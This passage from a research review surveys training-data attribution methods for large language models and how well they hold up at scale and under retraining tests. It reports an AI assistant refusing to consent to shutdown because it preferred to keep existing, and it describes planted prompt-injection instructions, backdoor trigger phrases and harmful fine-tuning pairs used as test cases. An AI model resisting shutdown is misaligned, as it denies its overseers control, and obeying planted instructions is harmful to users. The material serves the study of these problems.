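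This is stronger evidence than a deletion test alone, because the experimenters knew the cause in advance. But one Phi-3-mini test set had only 20 hand-written examples, and the other had only 22 successful attacks from 1,000 attempts. An injected command that takes over the whole reply is also unusually easy to find. ContextCite was less accurate when the effect was subtle. One planted instruction made Phi-3-mini mention 10-ball in an otherwise ordinary answer about a Japanese pool player, and ContextCite ranked the instruction in the top three but not first. Most of that reply still came from the article, so a score for the whole reply favoured the article's sentences. Scoring only the words "10-ball" would have been a fairer test of whether the method could find their source.

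In another case, the researchers hid a string in an article about Tupper Lake, in New York State, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss this subject even without the planted string. The benchmark counts the result as a failure, although ContextCite had probably found the real reason for the refusal. Running the model once on the original article before planting the string would have revealed the problem.

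## How far influence methods have been run on large models

Attribution to training data is harder to test at scale because computing the scores for a large model already takes a lot of work. The number of parameters does not measure progress well on its own. It also matters how much of the training data researchers searched, because they cannot find an influential document they never scored. The scores may also be wrong, so another measure of progress is the size of the largest model on which anyone has compared them with real retraining.

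### Ten million sequences and 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues report that before 2023, the largest network with published influence estimates was an image model with 300 million parameters. They computed estimates for four language models from the AI company Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. These were pretrained research models, and the estimates covered only the multilayer perceptron layers. Even with EK-FAC, the curvature tables for the largest model took too much memory, so the researchers split each table into two blocks and ignored the interactions between the blocks. In a test on the smallest model, splitting the tables changed the scores only slightly.

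For most of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, which was a fraction of the pretraining corpus. To choose this number, they first scanned 5 million sequences and fitted a curve to the highest scores. They used the curve to estimate how many unfiltered sequences they would have to scan to find ten that scored as high as the top ten from a keyword search. For most queries, the estimate was about 5 million. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop, but it doesn't guarantee that the search found the most influential sequences, and they think it probably missed some.

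### A request for consent to be shut down

One of the queries came from a conversation in which a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in America after independence, and another about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". The top sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, learns that the crew has to leave and asks why. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These passages share the theme of wanting to go on living with the assistant's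 reply, though few of its words.

Grosse and colleagues found the same contrast in other queries. When the assistant invented a comic career for Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, the small model's top 50 sequences shared words such as "Nickelback" with the reply, while the large model's were political satire, fake news and parodies. For search code with meaningless variable names, one of the small model's top sequences just repeated the letters A, B and C, while one of the large model's was the same algorithm in another programming language. The models differed less on simple facts, for which even the small model's top sequences often contained the answer.

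In a more systematic comparison, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. The influence was almost zero in the smallest model and rose with model size.

These results suggest that larger models draw on their training data more abstractly, but sequences whose scores came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant. Grosse and colleagues marked these sequences as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked of the rest. They do not know whether these sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. People they hired to read the top sequences for seven queries found most of them relevant. This makes the results plausible, but a passage can be relevant to an answer without having influenced it.

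The accuracy check on language models covered only the smallest one. On five queries, the EK-FAC scores matched the PBRF, the more local question described earlier, about as well as a much slower standard method, and better than gradient similarity. Grosse and colleagues thought retraining would take too much compute. The abstract matches therefore depend on scores for a 52-billion-parameter model that they did not check against retraining or the PBRF.

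The assistant in the shutdown conversation was also a fine-tuned model, larger than any of the four. The search therefore concerns how a pretrained model became able to produce such a reply. It cannot explain why the assistant gave that reply rather than a more cooperative one.

### Many small influences

Grosse and colleagues express a training sequence's influence as the estimated change in the log-probability of the whole answer if the training data contained one more copy of that sequence. A value of 0.1 would raise the answer's probability by about 10%, and a value of 1 would multiply it by 2.7. Across eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, values above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. It takes a far larger increase to make a paragraph-long reply likely, so they conclude that the model learned to produce such replies from many sequences together.

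In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the 10 million sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. That 1% is still 100,000 sequences, so someone who reads only the top ten sees a tiny part of what shaped the answer.

A method that gave low scores to everything would also make influence look widely spread. To rule this out, Grosse and colleagues tested six famous passages and quotations that the assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address and the first line of *Anna Karenina*. The highest-scoring training sequences always contained the passage itself, so the method can detect obvious copying. They found no clear case of such copying in the assistant's ordinary replies, though they may have missed subtler forms of memorisation.

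They also used the scores to look for patterns nobody had thought to test. For the statement that the first President of the United States was George Washington, the highest-scoring training sequences consistently mentioned the office before the name. To investigate, they invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and computed how much various made-up training sentences would influence it. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came after the office. Putting the name first lowered the score considerably. Deleting the office from a name-first sentence did not change the score, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

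Translation showed a similar effect. One sequence of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing the order of the languages reduced the influence to 0.030.

Grosse and colleagues point out that a model might still learn to reverse a fact during real training, through some process that the influence formula leaves out. But the search turned a vague question about how models generalise into a specific prediction, which researchers can test by training a model on sentences in both orders.

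The shutdown results led to a weaker inference. For the 52-billion-parameter model, most of the influential sequences were science fiction about lifelike machines, often ones that wanted to survive. Grosse and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that the assistant was imitating such stories, and as weak evidence that it was not planning to preserve itself. They cannot rule out planning, because a general ability to plan might come from so many examples that none would rank among the most influential.

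### Saving gradients for later searches

Grosse and colleagues had to recompute the training gradients for every new batch of queries. The later projection methods avoid this by saving the compressed gradients as an index.

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, an influence method, as a possible way to credit or pay the people whose data trains a model. It reports that LoGra scales to "billion-scale models and datasets" and is about as accurate as methods that need more compute in tests of what happens when the training data changes. The paper claims only initial potential for a practical data valuation system, which seems appropriately modest for a method that might determine payments.

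Chang and colleagues used their method, TrackStar, to search about 30 times as many tokens as Grosse and colleagues did. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through the English part of C4, a public collection of web text. That part contains 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. To find the passages behind a model's factual predictions, they scored every passage with TrackStar, without first narrowing down the candidates by keyword search.

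A search of a complete pretraining corpus is therefore possible, at least for a model and corpus of this size. An index of 365 million passages, with 65,536 two-byte numbers for each, would take up about 48 terabytes. Computing the gradients takes about half as much computation as the original training, which went through the corpus twice. The computation grows in proportion to the size of both the model and the corpus, so a model ten times as large, trained on a hundred times as much text, would need about a thousand times as much.

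### 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples

Li and colleagues applied their method, LoRIF, to Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They searched 3.8 million examples from its public fine-tuning data, but not its pretraining data. The queries were 1,000 responses the model had written to sampled prompts.

Li and colleagues also ran LoGra for comparison. It needed 1,815 gibibytes (GiB, each slightly more than a gigabyte) of stored gradients and took 18 minutes to score all the queries. LoRIF took less than four minutes with 334 GiB of gradients, or 14 minutes with 1,335 GiB. LoRIF was faster largely because it read less data. In a test on GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, LoGra spent 96% of its time loading gradients. These times exclude building the index, which requires computing a gradient for every example. Li and colleagues shortened the examples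 to reduce this computation, but say it can still be substantial.

Repeated retraining would have taken too much compute at this size, so the LoRIF paper used the tail-patch score from Chang and colleagues. This score is the increase in the probability of the queried response after the model trains for one more step on the highest-ranked examples. LoRIF scored 0.26% with the smaller index and 0.39% with the larger one, and LoGra scored 0.18%. The test intervenes on the model, but it measures the effect of seeing the examples again, not whether the model would have written the response if it had never seen them.

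A second comparison used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the top-ranked example for each query from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). LoRIF averaged 2.91 and LoGra 2.24. Like the human readers' judgments in the earlier work, these ratings measure plausibility.

Li and colleagues compared the influence scores with the results of retraining GPT2-small. They used the linear datamodeling score from the prompt experiments, but with random subsets of training data instead of random sets of sentences. A perfect ranking would score 1.

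| Method | Score on GPT2-small | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 241 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.058 | 210 seconds |

The methods with a saved index are much faster but somewhat less accurate. Even EK-FAC, the most accurate method in the table, predicts the effects of retraining only moderately well, on a model with less than 1/500 as many parameters as Apertus-70B.

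### 110 billion parameters and 512 sequences

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) presents a software library that runs several influence methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters. Much of the library's speed comes from how it represents gradients. Software can store the gradient for one layer and one training sequence either as a full table with an entry for every weight or as two shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, from which the table can be computed exactly.

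In the largest model used, some layers have 8,192 inputs and 49,152 outputs. The full table for such a layer has about 403 million entries, while the two lists have about 29 million for a sequence of 512 tokens. With sequences of more than about 7,000 tokens, the table would be smaller than the lists. The library estimates which form needs fewer computing resources for each layer and calculation. The choice doesn't change the scores, apart from rounding.

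Liu and colleagues timed the library on eight Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 graphics processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Every run scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens from WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. In total, that is about as much text as two novels. For the 110-billion-parameter model, they used four queries, and the library projected each layer's gradient to a 64 by 64 table.

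At that size the library processed 6.9 sequences per second with gradient similarity and 5.6 with EK-FAC, so the whole EK-FAC calculation took about 90 seconds, not counting loading the model. A competing library, Bergson, also ran gradient similarity on the largest model, at 4.9 sequences per second. But none of the three competing libraries could run EK-FAC on the 72-billion- or 110-billion-parameter models. The software for LoGra ran on models of up to 32 billion parameters but no larger, because it keeps a complete copy of the model on each processor, and the weights of the 72-billion-parameter model alone take about 145 gigabytes.

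This experiment measured speed and memory. Liu and colleagues tested accuracy separately, on three smaller pretrained models: GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B. They trained each model further on 512 sequences of 128 tokens, which took only 16 updates. They then picked 50 of the sequences at random and repeated this training 50 times, leaving out a different one of those 50 each time. They measured how each removal changed the loss on 64 new pieces of text, and calculated the rank correlation between those changes and the influence scores.

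| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| EK-FAC, projected gradients | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
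| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

AdamW-influence, a form of unrolling, did best on the 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues had the training record this method needs because they ran the training themselves. The two reduced versions average the results from ten random selections of gradient entries.

If scores and real effects both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.303 would mean that the method correctly picks which of two random training sequences has the greater effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A correlation of 0.633 would raise this to about 73%.

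On the largest model, Liu and colleagues timed gradient similarity, EK-FAC and K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction), but not AdamW-influence. Of the three timed methods, only EK-FAC was included in the accuracy test, and the projected version used in the timing runs had the lowest correlation in the table for the 7-billion-parameter model. Correlations also mostly fell as the models grew. The three models come from different families, so size may not be the only cause, but the trend gives no reason to expect more accurate scores at 110 billion parameters.

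The test conditions were also easier than pretraining. With only 16 updates, removing a sequence has little time to produce complicated effects, whereas a document seen early in pretraining affects a very large number of later updates. The correlations would probably be lower for pretraining data. The 50 sequences were a random sample, so the test does not measure how well a method finds the few most influential documents among millions.

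### What a full search would cost

For each method, the table below lists the largest model it was run on, the largest search, and the largest model on which these studies compared its scores with the results of retraining.

| Method | Model size | Data searched | Largest model checked by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC (Grosse and colleagues) | 52 billion | At least 10 million sequences, a fraction of the pretraining corpus | 7 billion, by Liu and colleagues |
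| LoGra (run by Li and colleagues) | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | 124 million, by Li and colleagues |
| TrackStar (Chang and colleagues) | 8 billion | 365 million passages, the whole pretraining corpus | 7 billion, by Liu and colleagues |
| LoRIF (Li and colleagues) | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | 124 million, by Li and colleagues |
| dattri-LLM (Liu and colleagues) | 110 billion | 512 sequences, for timing only | 7 billion, by Liu and colleagues |

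The largest search in the table was not run on the largest model, and the search for the model with 110 billion parameters covered by far the least data. No run in the table searched a complete pretraining corpus for a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

The speeds in *dattri-LLM* give a rough idea of what that would take. At 5.6 sequences per second, four H200 processors would need about three weeks to score 10 million sequences for the 110-billion-parameter model, and about 21 months to score the 160 billion tokens of C4. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would take about 110 years, or 40 days on 4,000 processors if the speed rose in proportion. These estimates extrapolate from a run of a minute and a half. A long run might be somewhat faster, because part of that time went into estimating the curvature, which need not take longer for a larger search, but coordinating thousands of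 processors would slow it down.

On these figures, a full search for a very large model would be extremely expensive, but a company that can afford to train such a model could probably afford it. Saving the projected gradients for later queries would take about 90 petabytes, assuming 2.3 million numbers per sequence as in the timing runs. Without saved gradients, the company would have to repeat the 40-day search for every new batch of answers it wanted to explain.

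## What retraining tests show about influence scores

A search that scores every training document can still return the wrong documents. The most direct check is a retraining test, in which researchers retrain the model without some of its examples and compare the predicted change in output with the real one. Influence scores are usually interpreted as estimates of that real change. But every test needs at least one new training run, so retraining tests are practical only for small models or for short fine-tuning of larger ones.

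### Leaving out one example, a group or a random subset

Leave-one-out retraining removes a single example per run, so checking the scores of 10,000 examples takes 10,000 runs, and researchers usually test a small random sample instead. A more basic problem is that two runs on identical data give different models, because training starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order. As a hypothetical example, suppose this randomness gives the loss on an answer a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one document raises the loss by 0.0001. We would need about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error.

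Removing a group of training examples produces a larger effect than removing a single example. The experimenter deletes the examples that a method ranks highest, retrains the model, and compares it with one retrained after deleting the same number at random. This is close to what someone cleaning a dataset would do. The comparison doesn't test whether the method ordered the deleted examples correctly or scored the remaining ones accurately.

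The linear datamodeling score uses random subsets instead. Let τᵢ be the score of training example i for some query. For each of many random subsets S, the experimenter trains a model on S, records its output f(S) for the query, and computes

prediction(S) = Σ τᵢ, summing over the examples i in S

The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the retrained models' actual outputs, averaged over queries. It is computationally efficient because researchers can reuse the same retrained models to test any number of queries and methods.

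Training noise lowers this score too. If half the variance in f(S) comes from random starting points and data order, even perfect predictions of the average outcome would correlate with the real outputs at only about 0.71. Training several models on each subset and averaging their outputs raises this maximum correlation but requires several times as many training runs.

### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

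If the examples' effects add up and training has no noise, the correlation over random subsets of a fixed size about equals the correlation between the scores and the real effects of single examples. The earlier calculation for pairs of examples then applies, and the table extends it to the top of a ranking, again assuming that scores and effects follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Random pairs in the right order | Share of the method's top 1% that belongs there |
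|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 60% | about 6% |
| 0.9 | 86% | about 55% |

With 10,000 training documents and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 highest-scoring documents would include about six of the 100 that are truly most influential. That is six times better than chance and might be good enough for choosing which documents to inspect, but it would be a poor basis for telling a publisher that a particular article shaped an answer. Even at a correlation of 0.9, nearly half the list would be wrong, although most of the wrong entries would still have fairly large effects.

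A handful of documents may have far larger effects than the rest. If so, a method can find them and still have a low correlation overall.

### Early failures on image classifiers

Basu and colleagues tested influence functions on networks of increasing size in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers. On ImageNet, a large image collection, they were highly imprecise. Accuracy also depended on the test image and on weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small.

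Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) returned to these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They started with cases where the formula's assumptions hold, then examined the procedures researchers use to validate it. The quality of those procedures matters for every result in this section, because a low correlation can come from a poor test as well as a poor estimate.

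As described earlier, Bae and colleagues explained that the formula estimates the PBRF, a small adjustment to the finished model, rather than the result of retraining. Later work has largely accepted this. *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) repeats that influence functions were meant to approximate retraining but come closer to the PBRF. *Steering by Influence* (2026) goes further and calls the damped Gauss-Newton version an exact influence on the PBRF, where "exact" applies to an infinitely small change in an example's weight.

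### Planted examples in fine-tuned language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) avoided leave-one-out retraining by planting examples whose effect they knew. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful question-and-answer pairs with harmless ones, and the fine-tuned model then answered other harmful requests. A good method should rank the 20 harmful pairs as the most influential on those answers.

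The influence methods were gradient similarity, the repeated Hessian products that Koh and Liang used, and an approximation called DataInf that needs less compute. RepSim, the comparison method, measures how similar two texts are by comparing the network's internal states at their last tokens, without using gradients. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example was harmful.

| Harmful share of the data | Best influence method, Llama2 | RepSim, Llama2 | Best influence method, Mistral | RepSim, Mistral |
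|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 98.3% |
| 8% | 7.3% | 97.7% | 21.2% | 96.0% |

The share in the first column is also the success rate of picking an example at random. The best influence method for Llama2 succeeded 8% of the time, no better than chance, and the other two almost never succeeded.

RepSim seems to perform less well further down its ranking. For Mistral at 8%, its top 20 contained only 16% of the harmful pairs, compared with 10% to 11% for the influence methods.

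The second task was to match a test question to training examples of the same type. Influence methods scored 94% to 99% on arithmetic problems but only 27% to 44% on recognising emotions, while RepSim scored at least 88% on both. The third task used planted trigger phrases that set off a particular behaviour. With five triggers, the influence methods identified the right one in 16% to 43% of cases, and RepSim did so in at least 95%.

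Li and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors, and the second is that it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has converged. The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. This last point seems overstated, because the formula translates the parameter change into a change in the target, such as the log-probability of an answer. However, a log-probability can change without the model writing anything different.

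Tests with planted examples don't measure the effect of removing a single document. Removing one of 20 similar harmful pairs may change almost nothing, so a score near zero could be correct. Harmful pairs also resemble harmful requests, which favours methods based on similarity. Still, the 20 pairs clearly mattered as a group, since Llama2 complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data and 90% after fine-tuning on the mixture that included them. For a request about insider trading, DataInf ranked a harmless text about recycling paper first, which would not help anyone find the cause.

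*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the same group's next paper, used planted data to test six published influence methods on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the task was to find harmful data, 90% to 98% of the top ten examples chosen by LESS, which adjusts gradients for the optimiser used in training, were correct, compared with less than 4% for the standard influence function. When the task was to find examples with a planted trigger, only 6% to 24% of LESS's top ten were correct. The paper's own method, which compares internal states and their gradients, scored 99% or more on both tasks. Its developers also designed the tests, so independent results would be more convincing, but the results still show that methods grouped under the name "influence functions" can differ widely in accuracy, and that one method can do well on one task and poorly on another.

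### MAGIC and the history of one training run

MAGIC, an influence method, did far better in a retraining test. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, begin by splitting the average squared error of a prediction f̂ into two parts. Here f is the output after retraining, and E averages over random starting points and data orders:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can reduce only the first part. The second part is training noise, which the choice of data doesn't explain. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate this noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data, which has a definite answer.

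To answer it, they give every training example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in the real run and 0 if the example is missing. The prediction is a straight line:

f̂(w) = f(1, …, 1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂wᵢ

MAGIC is based on the same idea as influence functions, but instead of using a Hessian at the end of training, it computes the derivatives exactly by working backwards from the output through every update of the training run.

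To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions and answers, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the earlier methods scored 0.25. MAGIC's predictions matched the size of the changes as well as their order. The predictions become less accurate as the deleted share grows, as expected of a linear prediction.

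So the weak correlations of earlier methods did not reflect a limit on what can be known about training data. However, the better estimate needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for each answer, which takes at least about as much computation as the training itself. That is manageable for a short fine-tuning run. For a model whose pretraining cost millions of dollars, explaining each answer would cost a similar amount, unless the analyst combined several answers into one target.

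MAGIC also requires the starting parameters, the exact order of the data and the ability to reproduce every update. Training must also be smooth, which means roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and although Ilyas and Engstrom note that one can often construct a smooth counterpart, this has to be done before training. Someone with a model already trained in the usual way may therefore be unable to use the method, even with complete records.

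### Where estimates from a training run go wrong

Unrolling methods approximate the same calculation with less computation. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of these methods into three groups. Some errors arise because the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the developer used. Others come from the straight-line approximation. The rest, which were comparatively small, come from rounding and from graphics processors that do not always produce identical results.

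The ground truth is the final model's loss after retraining with an example removed from one update and the rest of the training schedule unchanged. This is a narrower change than deleting a document from the dataset, because a model that goes through its data three times would still train on that document twice.

The largest error of the first kind concerned the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Existing formulas assumed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its current gradient. But developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Removing an example changes both averages, so it alters later updates in ways the SGD formula misses. AdamW-influence, which did best in the *dattri-LLM* comparison,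 tracks these averages as well as the parameters, and needs about three times the memory and computation.

The table shows rank correlations with the ground truth for models trained with AdamW. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small network on MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
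| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

When Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST networks with SGD, the order reversed, and SGD-influence did better in every case. So the advantage comes from matching the optimiser actually used, and an outsider who does not know how a developer trained a model cannot be sure which formula to use. The largest relative improvement was a sixfold increase on an image network, but it only raised the correlation from 0.015 to 0.090.

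After this correction, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the number of updates after the removal and with the learning rate, because larger updates move the model further from the line. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the training data from 512 to 1,024 blocks of text cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At 10⁻⁵, it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

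This pattern is a problem for pretraining, in which hundreds of thousands of updates may follow a document. It also means that the highest correlations come from runs in which the model hardly changed. The small network reached a correlation of 0.948 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. AdamW typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per update, so over the run's 78 updates no parameter would have moved by much more than 0.00008. Llama's learning rate was set to rise gradually over the first 100 updates, but its run had only 64, so the rate never reached the values in the table.

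Deng and colleagues also derived a formula for identifying, without retraining, which examples have the least reliable estimates. On the MNIST networks, its correlation with the size of the real errors was 0.83 to 0.89. They have not validated it on language models, but if it works there, it could be as useful to an investigator as a better score.

They then used the scores to select training data. Measuring influence over the next few updates usually worked at least as well as measuring it over the whole run, and the best number of updates grew as the learning rate fell, from 5 at a rate of 10⁻² to 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. When Llama 3.2-1B trained on the better-scoring half of each batch, selection with AdamW-influence gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.89, against 2.03 with SGD-influence. The whole study took about 400 hours of processor time. On language models,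 the comparisons with the ground truth used at most 1,024 training sequences and measured the real effects of only 50 examples per setting.

### Do different methods find the same documents?

Even without retraining, researchers can at least check whether methods agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate embedding models, and three counted shared words. Each method scored 1,000 random documents per model.

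The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible, and even among gradient methods, rankings often agreed only weakly. These patterns changed little across base models and datasets.

Schoenegger and Roth also trained a simple classifier to predict, from one method's scores, which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy consistently exceeded 75% only for pairs of methods that use the same kind of information. Among mixed pairs, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. The classifier predicted well between plain gradient methods and the Hessian-based one, although their average rank correlation was negligible. They take this to mean that two methods can agree on which of two documents matters more while disagreeing on the full ranking.

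That interpretation is hard to accept, because a full ranking is made up of such pairs. The classifier has a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that always gives the opposite order counts as a perfect predictor. An accuracy of 75% on a query therefore means the two methods order about 75% of pairs the same way, or about 75% the opposite way. If the average rank correlation is near zero, the methods probably agree on some queries and reverse each other on others. Someone who substituted the method that needs less compute would sometimes get a roughly reversed ranking, without knowing for which queries.

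Agreement among the methods also doesn't show that they are accurate, since all twelve could share an error, and one that disagrees with the rest could be right. But when two rankings are unrelated, at most one of them can closely match the effects of retraining. An investigator who picks a method after seeing the results could find one that supports almost any claim about where an answer came from, a risk that Schoenegger and Roth mention themselves.

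### When shared words are enough

BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information about the model. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Akyürek and colleagues that BM25 can rival or beat influence methods at finding the documents that state a fact.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, found a similar result for sentences that a model had written itself. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on Wikipedia summaries and on books. Their method, DABGO, briefly trains one copy of the finished model to make a generated sentence more likely and another copy to make it less likely. It ranks highest the training examples whose loss differs most between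 the two copies. To compare methods, they used the tail-patch score, which measures how one more training step on the top-ranked examples changes the sentence's probability, but they counted changes in either direction. The table gives the change in percent.

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
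| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

On Wikipedia, BM25 found the single most effective example more reliably than any influence method. On the books, where style mattered more than facts, DABGO did far better than the other methods with 20 examples. TrackStar did poorly throughout, though Berdoz and colleagues ran it without the query-dependent part of its curvature correction.

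For four sentences from the book model, they also deleted the top 20, 50 or 100 examples and retrained from scratch. The loss on those sentences rose most when they deleted the examples DABGO chose. Four sentences is a very small sample, but the experiment directly measured the effect of removing pretraining data.

Kowal and colleagues ran retraining tests on larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Half of each fine-tuning dataset contained flawed material, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such material can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the top-ranked groups, fine-tuned again and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. Their own method, which traces a direction in the network's internal states that represents the trait, worked best on Qwen2.5-7B. A much simpler method, which scores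 each example by how strongly it activates that direction, did about as well as influence functions in many settings. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds.

*DATE-LM* (2025) benchmarks attribution methods for three uses: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simple baselines that do not estimate influence were sometimes good enough. The rankings also depended on details of the evaluation. For example, word matching has an advantage in fact-tracing tests if the right documents share the query's wording, so *DATE-LM* tries to remove that advantage.

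A text search is a good first step for finding where a model could have learned a fact. A good match shows that the training data contained the statement, but not that the model would have answered differently without that document. Searching for shared words is of little use for questions about style or behaviour.

### Testing on a small model instead

If data affects small and large models in the same way, researchers could run retraining tests on a small model and apply the results to a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) tested this by training models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same set of data mixtures. The small models took 175 times less computation. Their losses correlated highly with those of the large models across the mixtures, so a mixture that helped the small model on some test usually helped the large one too. How strongly the losses correlated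 depended on the test and on the size of the small model.

This supports using small models to choose between sources of data, such as more code or more web text. It is weaker evidence for using them to trace individual documents, because changing a whole mixture has a much larger and more regular effect than removing one page. Grosse and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring sequences for the same answer differed greatly between their smallest and largest models. If those estimates are roughly right, a small model could predict which publishers' archives matter to a large one and still identify the wrong articles.

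## What closed commercial systems let outsiders examine

An outsider would need a commercial chatbot's training data to find out whether a publisher's archive affects the chatbot, even if the test used a small stand-in model. Customers reach the leading commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive replies. The company decides what else the API returns. OpenAI documents these decisions in detail. Its leading model in November 2026 was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

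### Probabilities and hidden reasoning

OpenAI's current models usually write out reasoning before they reply. As of November 25, 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so neither returns log-probabilities. Developers also can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models as of November 22, so the same presumably applies to them. They can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models can return log-probabilities with reasoning off.

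The restriction is older than GPT-6. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an API error message for GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

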